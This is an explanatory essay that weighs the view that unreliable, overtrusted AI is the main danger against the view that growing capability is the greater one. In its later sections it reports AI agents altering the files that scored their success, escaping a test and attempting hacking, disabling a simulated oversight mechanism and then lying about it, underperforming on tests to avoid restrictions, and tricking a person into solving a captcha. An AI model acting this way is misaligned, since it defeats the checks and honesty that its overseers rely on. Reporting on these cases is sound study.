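# The warning that unreliable AI is dangerous because people trust it too much

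## The terms of the debate and the people in it

The reliability critique of artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that the main danger of AI lies in giving authority to systems that make mistakes. The best-known reliability critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of the AI industry's claims. In this view, a hospital, a court or an army gets into trouble when people act on a machine's wrong output, which can happen without the machine outwitting anyone. Catastrophic-risk advocates think the main danger is highly capable AI that causes mass death or escapes human control. Others think imperfect AI is worth deploying anyway, and some think warnings of extinction help unreliable AI to spread.

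In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender declines to define the term because it lumps together programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and produce text. Most of the dispute, though, concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### How a language model produces an answer

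A language model answers a question by calculating how likely each possible next "token" (usually a word or part of one) is, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating until the answer ends. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers shape its answers, often by asking people to rate them and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Many chatbots also search the web or write out long reasoning before answering.

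Nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true. When the probable sentence is false, the AI system produces a hallucination, which is a false statement that it generates and presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked one leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

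Language models get birthdays wrong but almost never misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that a program can learn and birthdays don't. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, makes the comparison with a program that sorts pet photos. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training would let it work out a pet's birthday from a photo.

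Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is a yes/no test, which they call Is-It-Valid: take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort them. Any language model can sit this test, since one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Their result is that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

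error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. It should be close to zero after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that improvement already. So the model will make errors where the facts have no pattern and sorting is little better than chance.

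The theorem also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places, but they are more likely to miss one that appears only once, in an obituary. The estimate assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real training text has many.

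Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is avoidable, since a program with a fixed list of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) compares their account with a more pessimistic proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the truth as hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know". But an admission of ignorance is very different from a confident falsehood for someone deciding whether to act on an answer.

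### Why guessing pays

Post-training should teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it largely fails to because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

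OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show that a model's accuracy can hide how often it gives wrong answers. On a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, the company's older model o4-mini got 24% right and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But the older model gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and declined 1%, while the newer one gave wrong answers to 26% and declined 52%.

Human raters, too, often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A plausible made-up answer can therefore earn a higher reward in training than an admission of ignorance.

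As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that the mainstream tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. A model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*). That is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9. Below that, "I don't know" scores better. The logic is hard to fault, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much it would reduce hallucination, and they concede that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad.

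Models have since improved. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of a test's factual questions right. The article comes from a small news site relaying figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the exact number deserves some caution. The 45% floor matters because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

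### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds across repeated and varied cases. A single average score does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose two programs each process 100 insurance claims and get 90 right. Program A fails only on the ten handwritten claims, while program B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any claim. An office using program A can send the handwritten claims to a clerk and have very little to worry about, but with program B it must check all 100 claims or accept about ten errors that it can't locate. If the office runs every claim five times, program A gets the same 90 right each time, while program B has only a 59% chance of getting a given claim right on all five runs.

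Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a measure that picks up this difference. For each task they take *p*, the share of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. Program A scores a perfect 1, because every *p* is either 1 or 0. Program B scores 0.64. They call this outcome consistency, and it is one of twelve measures that they group under four questions:

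- Consistency: does the system behave the same way when the same task comes round again?
- Robustness: does it cope when conditions change?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it is right?
- Safety: when it fails, how bad are the consequences?

A system with poor robustness is brittle, meaning it tends to fail abruptly when a case differs from those it was trained or tested on. Program A is brittle if its makers only ever gave it typed claims. This does little harm as long as the office knows about it, but it causes trouble when nobody knows which cases the program can't handle. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

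They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, and found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years but reliability only slightly. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, and most coped well with faulty tools. But they still gave different results on identical runs, and many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The evidence is narrow because it comes from only two sets of tasks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks, and the study predates the models of late 2026.

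The systems in that study were AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, accounts or other software. In one of the two sets, agents played airline staff who change bookings and issue refunds. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time.

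How much this matters depends on delegated authority, which is the power a system has to decide, act or shape a decision, including through people who approve its output. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what the system proposes. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their errors. They also think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. The safeguard works only if the reviewer catches the errors. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or to miss problems it doesn't flag.

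Older industries have a routine for this. Aviation relies on pre-deployment approval, a rule that a maker must show a system is safe before selling it or using it for a given purpose. US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Airlines also collect reports of near misses, in which someone caught an error before it did serious harm.

### How capable the leading systems are in late 2026

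In this debate, an AI can be highly capable and still be unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts, so it failed at least once on more than a third of them (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *How good are Fable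 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from her own workplace, the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

### ELIZA and the readiness to trust

Worry about misplaced trust is much older than these systems. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by following simple rules. As Bender describes it, some rules swapped "you" and "I" and turned a statement into a question, and others matched a keyword to a stock reply. A user who typed something about "everybody" might be asked whom in particular they had in mind. The famous version of ELIZA imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back at them, so Weizenbaum did not have to give it any knowledge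 of the world.

Joseph Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules behind his chatbot, ELIZA, would realize that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and professional psychologists discussed using it to bring therapy to more people. The tendency to attribute understanding to a program that produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect. The linguist Emily Bender's explanation is that people make sense of words by working out what the speaker must have meant, so they imagine a mind behind any fluent text, even when there is none. If she is right, knowing how a chatbot works only partly protects people from this mistake.

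Ten years later Weizenbaum concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This claim is stronger than the one most reliability critics make today. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but argued that they should not do so at all. A lower error rate would not have changed his mind, though it should reassure someone who objects to the errors.

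### The four positions

The reliability critics include Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. They think that today's systems make errors that are hard to predict, that people trust these systems too much, and that institutions are giving the systems authority anyway.

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The best-known advocates of taking this risk seriously are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many advocates have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. The advocates think that fixing AI's errors doesn't remove the danger, because a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal is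 worse than one that pursues it badly.

Defenders of deploying imperfect AI compare it with what people would otherwise have, which may be a tired doctor or no doctor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a similar view. They describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and that society can manage with familiar tools. They also co-wrote the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which provides some of the critics' best figures.

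Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna hold that warnings of extinction help unreliable AI to spread, because they make the technology seem powerful and therefore worth buying. Bender calls AI a "parlor trick" whose fluent text makes unrelated products sold under the same name seem more credible. She and Marcus have similar views on what the systems can't do, but they are not close allies. In her article, she faults him for writing that the brain is a biological computer, an assumption she thinks has misled the whole field.

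## The case that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable and trusted

The reliability critics have made their argument piecemeal, in books, interviews, papers and blog posts. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. AI systems make errors that are hard to foresee.
2. The systems seem competent, so people trust them more than their reliability warrants.
3. Institutions give the systems power to act, or to shape what people do.
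4. The harm from an error depends more on what the system has access to than on how intelligent it is.

If all four are true, an AI system can do great harm without being very intelligent, and a more intelligent successor won't necessarily be safer.

The argument depends on all of its premises. An office that knows where its program fails can send those cases to a clerk, and people who distrust a program will check its output. A program with no power over anything important does little damage, even if it is unreliable and trusted. In Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus imagined a shop that recommends his book about learning the guitar to someone who liked his book about AI. If the reader hates it, they have lost $25 or less. He thought AI had mostly proved useful for tasks like this, which don't require high reliability,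 unlike driving and medicine.

Even so, the premises show only that unreliable AI is a serious danger. To call it the main danger, a critic must also think that highly capable AI is far off, or less dangerous than people fear. Mitchell (2019) thought both. She wrote in an op-ed that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", and that it would need common sense and social judgment, which would temper its pursuit of its goals. Her second point looks weaker now, because GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what its users want is some evidence that an AI can be highly skilled and still lack common sense.

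### Why the errors are hard to foresee

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, used a program that approves loans to explain the problem. With millions of past applications for small consumer loans, all in the same format, the program will find patterns better than any human reader could. It will begin to do poorly if it has only a few thousand loans to complicated businesses, because there are fewer examples and each is harder to compare with the rest. The program has a "comfort zone", and nobody can say exactly where it ends. If an executive asks whether a program that does well in the United Kingdom would also do well in Brazil, its makers have no good answer.

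Marcus describes the same weakness in neural networks, the type of program behind most of today's AI. They do well on new cases that are similar to the examples they learned from and badly on cases that are very different. He told Carnegie Council that he reached this view in the 1990s by comparing networks with children. In an experiment he published in 1999, infants listened to made-up sentences for two minutes and could then tell whether sentences with new words followed the same pattern, which the neural networks he was studying could not do. Marcus noted that Yoshua Bengio, now a leading advocate of the view that AI poses a catastrophic risk, had also come to stress this weakness. The two camps disagree much less on this point than their public arguments suggest.

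Testing can miss dangerous failures because there are far more combinations of ordinary things than anyone can test. Marcus told Hendrix (2022), in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, about a Tesla that would have hit a person holding a stop sign if nobody had been supervising it. He said the car's software had learned from pictures of people and pictures of stop signs, but not from pictures of people carrying stop signs. He offered no evidence about Tesla's training data, but if he was right, the software could have passed separate tests on people and on stop signs and still had this problem.

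### Who made the argument, and what they wanted done

The idea that access matters more than intelligence appeared as early as 2014, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. In it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people. He thought it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists, an AI or a random process controlled them. Society would have to deal with the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and he thought talk of AI taking over distracted from that.

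Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist and author of *The Master Algorithm* (2015), coined the well-known slogan that people fear computers will become smart enough to take over the world, when the trouble is that they are stupid and have already done so. He made a similar point in Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, adding that because computers make so many decisions for us, we are better off if they are more intelligent.

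Domingos wanted more capable machines and was happy to give them authority. In an interview with Worrall (2015), *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, he said doctors and lawyers were much easier to automate than street sweepers. He also opposed a ban on robot soldiers, because robots don't get angry or frightened. Most of today's reliability critics would find both opinions alarming.

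Kleinberg and Mullainathan ended their essay with a more cautious version of this warning. All-powerful machines might become a problem one day, they wrote, but a more urgent one was "putting machines in charge of decisions that they don't have the intelligence to make". They hoped people could learn when to trust a program's recommendations and where to use it, even without following every step of its reasoning. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that there was a risk of machines taking over, but thought the risk came from people depending on them too much.

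Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called for a different kind of AI in their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. Marcus thinks more data won't fix the errors, because the systems lack basic knowledge of how the world works. A person who sees ripples in a stream that look like a car, for example, ignores the resemblance because they know cars don't float. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older techniques that store such knowledge explicitly.

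These writers agree that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable and trusted, but they disagree about the remedy. If the problem is that computers are stupid, then smarter computers should solve it, as Domingos thought. A critic who rejects that remedy has to show that reliability, or people's ability to catch errors, lags behind capability. The best evidence on reliability so far comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who found that it has improved much more slowly than accuracy.

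### Systems that never worked

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, went further and argued that many AI products on the market simply don't work. They started from a database of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had claimed that the technology was AI or data-driven and its failure had reportedly caused harm. Their taxonomy has four groups:

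- **Impossible tasks.** Researchers at Harrisburg University announced a program that would infer criminality from a person's face. No amount of engineering could make this work, because faces don't contain the information.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. According to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which fought the cuts that followed, the state had to throw out two-thirds of its records first because they contained errors or made no sense.
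- **Failures after deployment.** Someone asked Google what to do when having a seizure, and the search engine returned a list of things *not* to do.
- **Communication failures.** The ACLU ran Amazon's facial recognition service at its default setting and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should demand 95% or 99% confidence, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

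The cases show how AI fails but not how often, because a database of incidents leaves out the systems that work. Some of the cases involved fairly simple programs, but these can still do a lot of damage. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought people trust these programs because the programs act like us, so we assume that they think like us. Raji and colleagues add that sales claims lead customers to expect too much of a product and then to rely on it too heavily. They found the same confidence among people with nothing to sell. They complain that guidelines on AI ethics usually encourage the public to trust AI, when the guidelines should push companies to earn that trust. They call this habit of taking for granted that AI works the "functionality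 assumption".

They think people who fear losing control of AI make the same assumption, because worrying that AI will work too well presupposes that it works. This was a fairly strong reply in June 2022, when they could describe such fears as extremely premature and call that judgment uncontroversial. The judgment is controversial now that Hinton and Bengio reject it. The reply also treats "working" as a single property, but a system can be very good at finding flaws in software and poor at following instructions. An AI would only need to work well at dangerous tasks to be dangerous.

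### Marcus's mediocre AI

Marcus had worked out the argument by the time ChatGPT came out. In April 2022 he told Hendrix that we were at "the worst moment of AI", because the tools behaved erratically and "yet we're giving them power" over jobs, loans and medical advice. That December, in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, Marcus (2022) described systems that would, if asked, explain why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. He also reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because too few were right.

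In March 2023, Marcus named this danger "MAI risk" in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He distinguished it from the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean superintelligent machines beyond our control. MAI stands for mediocre AI, a system that is unreliable but widely deployed, both in how many people use it and in how much of the world the software can reach. His example was the company Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software.

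Marcus thought "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which often comes down to access. In principle, he wrote, one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. The example leaves out how the idiot got the codes. Somebody would have to give them to him, whereas a cleverer agent might find a way to take them. Access and intelligence are therefore easy to separate only while people decide what the system can reach. Lanier's drone example has the same problem, since a random process can't hide from the police or look for a way round a lock. Marcus himself mentioned OpenAI's report that a language model had tricked a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out. In that case, the model's ability helped it get access.

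Much of Marcus's essay concerns a second danger, which is that criminals and terrorists use language models for fraud and propaganda. A model that writes convincing scam emails is dangerous because it writes well. A scammer doesn't care whether the emails are true, and Marcus had already observed that hallucination can be a virtue for propagandists. These harms are real, but they don't come from people trusting a system with a job it can't do, so better reliability would do little to prevent them.

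Marcus did not claim that mediocre AI was the only danger, or even the greatest. In the same week, he and Elon Musk both signed an open letter expressing concern about AI, and he wrote that the choice between present and future risks was "not an either/or situation". When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI against other threats, he answered that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but we should still work on sepsis. He counts as a reliability critic because his near-term worry is unreliable AI.

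### How a better system can do more harm

A more accurate system can do more harm if people trust it more and check it less carefully. Suppose an office uses a system that makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the 10,000 errors, so 1,000 get through and do harm. The office then buys a better system that gets only 3% wrong, or 3,000 decisions. But the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only half of its errors, so 1,500 get through.

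| | Decisions | Wrong | Errors | Caught | Harmful errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older system | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Better system, trusting reviewers | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Better system, careful reviewers | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 90% | 300 |
| Better system, careful reviewers, more work | 500,000 | 3% | 15,000 | 90% | 1,500 |

The number of harmful errors is:

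decisions × error rate × share of errors missed

The new system cut the error rate to less than a third of its previous level, but the share of errors that reviewers missed rose from 10% to 50%. To let fewer errors through than before, the office's reviewers would have to catch more than two-thirds of the new system's errors.

Reviewers might become less careful with the new system because they would find something wrong in only about one case in 33, compared with about one in ten with the older system, so checking starts to feel like a waste of time. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if the engineers fixed the obvious ones first. Even careful reviewing doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the last row of the table, the office gives the better system five times as much work and still ends up with 1,500 harmful errors, although each decision is much safer.

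These figures are invented and show only that the effect is possible. Measuring how many errors real reviewers miss requires experiments. The example also compares two AI systems with each other but not with using no AI. If clerks working without AI got 2% of the same 100,000 decisions wrong and nobody checked their work, 2,000 errors would get through, and either system would be an improvement.

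### Can AI be both stupid and dangerous?

Many people feel that critics contradict themselves when they call AI both unreliable and dangerous, because nobody would need to fear a technology that works so badly. The technology journalist Casey Newton centered a late 2024 essay on a version of this contrast, between people who think AI is fake and "sucks" and people who think it is real and dangerous. He used Marcus as his main example of a skeptic.

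Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called this a false dichotomy. He replied that a stupid AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and that an army could aim weapons with an AI that hallucinates. He also denied thinking that AI is fake. He thinks language models are overrated but "already powerful (though unreliable and untrustworthy) and therefore dangerous".

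The weapons example answers the objection better than the propaganda example does, because in the weapons case the error itself causes the harm. The word "stupid" doesn't distinguish low capability from low reliability. A system that failed at everything would normally be harmless, since people would stop using it. The dangerous system works well enough that people stop checking it but is still wrong often enough to hurt someone. Even systems that fail completely are sometimes adopted, though. Raji and colleagues cite New York's transit authority, which went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

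The objection does work against critics who insist that AI has no intelligence at all. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar, took this position in an October 2026 op-ed for Random Lengths News, arguing that the core problem is unintelligent AI in critical domains. He cited AI systems that got loose during a test at OpenAI, communicated through outside websites and tried to hack into another company. He concluded that they were too unintelligent to follow basic instructions. They did break the rules, but coordinating a hacking attempt suggests some competence. Marcus's version is consistent with such an event because it doesn't depend on the systems being useless.

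### From "it can't do this" to "you can't depend on it"

The critics used to rely much more on examples of things that AI could not do. Mind Matters (2019) warned that it is perilous to let programs we don't understand make our decisions. It used a sentence about an axe that can't cut down a tree because "it" is too thick or too small. People know at once that "thick" refers to the tree and "small" to the axe, but such sentences were very difficult for computers at the time. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, a story in which a thirsty person pours some grape juice into their cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank it and died. In 2022 Marcus still told Hendrix that AI "can't read" and that no system could watch a movie and tell you who did what to whom.

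Chatbots now handle the axe and the juice easily. Marcus accepts that newer models get the examples he and Davis published right, but says the examples are presumably in the training data by now. He thinks Newton confused fixing one example with fixing a whole class of errors. In late 2024, Marcus maintained that none of the areas of weakness he and Davis had listed, such as reasoning about cause and effect, was anywhere near robustly solved. He has also become more willing to name successes. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he wrote that the biggest win so far was probably in computer programming. Mitchell's emphasis has shifted in a similar way. The Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019) said her *Artificial Intelligence* exposes AI's limits. Her June 2026 essay (listed on The Yale Review's *Melanie Mitchell* page) is called "Jagged Intelligence", a phrase for systems that do some hard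 things brilliantly and fail at some easy ones.

To some extent, this argument moves the goalposts. Marcus told Hendrix in 2022 that systems didn't understand what they were talking about, and that he didn't think current techniques could fix this. That was a claim about capability, and much of the evidence he offered for it is now out of date. But he was already concerned about reliability. In the same interview, he said that it was easy to build a prototype of a driverless car and hard to build one that is reliable in all circumstances.

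The newer claim has its own weakness because it is much harder to refute. A system that does a task refutes the claim that AI can't do it, but the claim that people can't depend on AI to do it is compatible with any number of successes, and a single embarrassing mistake seems to confirm it. To make the newer claim testable, a critic has to say how often a system may fail at a given job, then count its failures on new cases that its makers could not have trained it on. Aviation regulators have already specified such a figure for catastrophic errors, but a tool that suggests code to a programmer who tests every line could be useful with an error rate many millions of times higher.

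## The case that growing capability is the greater danger

People who warn of catastrophic risk from AI accept that today's systems make many mistakes. They consider growing capability the greater danger because they expect the mistakes to become rarer, while the harm a competent system could do keeps growing. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reported that Hinton made a version of this argument at a conference that August, saying that as AI systems get smarter, they will have "more and more ability to escape control". Hinton also said that today's chatbots can answer any question, though they "occasionally just make stuff up", which is the problem reliability critics emphasize.

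### How a competent system ends up with the wrong goal

An AI system can pursue the wrong goal without being malicious or conscious. When Bengio writes that a system "tries" to do something, he means only that training has produced behavior that looks like trying, according to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026). Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

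*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways an AI system can learn to do something its developers didn't intend. In the first, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In the second, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

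Making the coin agent more consistent would not help. If it missed the moved coin every time, it would get a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, which rates an agent that always fails as highly as one that always succeeds. This failure is harmless because anyone watching can see it. The advocates worry about a much more capable system whose developers don't notice the problem until it has real power.

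Bengio thinks current training methods make such failures likely. Developers reward what human raters approve of, but nobody can specify exactly which behavior is acceptable in every situation. A more capable agent is therefore better at reward hacking, or finding loopholes in the rules that let it earn the reward without doing what the developers meant. In the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI's agents reportedly worked out how to alter the files that determined whether they had succeeded.

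Soares takes this further in his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that today's methods would leave a superintelligent AI with goals nobody meant it to have, and that humanity would almost certainly not survive. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he compares facing such an AI to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but not which piece would deliver checkmate. This is a fair reply to people who demand to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone. But it assumes that the AI is already far better than people at everything that matters, and it leaves out the possibility that people could switch the AI off.

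### Mistakes that nobody can correct afterwards

If a hospital's AI misreads a scan, the patient may die, but the hospital can find the fault and protect the next patient. Those who see growing capability as the greater danger think people may not get a second chance after losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that "it would be hard for humanity to recover".

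Some experts think the risk of human extinction from AI deserves attention even if it is unlikely. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the chance is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 or practically zero.

Errors currently provide some protection against loss of control. Bengio and colleagues found that when models show worrying behavior in the laboratory, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught. An agent that bungles one step in a hundred will struggle to complete a long secret plan, just as it struggles with a long office task. Making agents more reliable, as the critics want, would therefore weaken this accidental protection.

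Unreliability was never a strong safeguard. Hinton pointed out that a cyberattacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attack. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of a test environment on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A system could therefore be far too unreliable to process insurance claims and still be able to cause a serious breach. The 63% figure might be too high, because copies of the same model may all get stuck at the same obstacle.

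### People who want to cause mass deaths

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Misuse doesn't require the AI to have a wrong goal, because the user supplies one. Here too the danger comes from competence, since a chatbot that hallucinates laboratory advice would be little help to a terrorist.

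Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of specialized AI tools for biology, which found that 23% of the highest-performing ones had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so practically anyone could get them. There is much less evidence that such tools would lead to weapons. AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory, and studies of real weapons development are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems.

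### The evidence that capability is growing quickly

The advocates' best-known evidence is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*, Hinton used the same figure in December 2025 to predict that AI would handle months-long software projects within a few years.

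The estimate that task length doubles every seven months now looks too slow. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the research group METR, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the tasks become about 17 times as long in a year, compared with about three times as long at the seven-month rate. But METR's main measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A critic concerned about reliability can accept all these numbers, since nobody would put a system that fails half the time in charge of a hospital ward.

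The other evidence concerns how models behave. Yoshua Bengio told *Transformer* in February 2026 that some of his concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio wrote in the abstract of his 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as AI gets better at reasoning and planning.

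These experiments show that the behavior is possible, but not how common it is. In the oversight experiment, the researchers told the models to achieve their goal "at all costs", an instruction that invites such behavior. Outside the laboratory, a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute found that user reports of deception by AI rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele*. Some of that rise may reflect more people using agents.

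In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. This was five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so their assessment of what agents can do on their own may already be out of date.

### What the advocates said in late 2026

The warnings became more urgent in the autumn. Soares said in an interview published on October 21 that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported that Hinton said on November 11 that he had heard Christiano warn that AI could take control within 18 months, and found this terrifying. Two days later, Hinton took part in a meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı.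 "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) reported that he wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do with medicines. On November 24, CBS News ran the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

The advocates' probabilities are hard to compare because they refer to different events under different conditions:

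| Who | When | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| Hinton | April 2025 | 10–20% | AI eventually taking control from humans |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control within three years |
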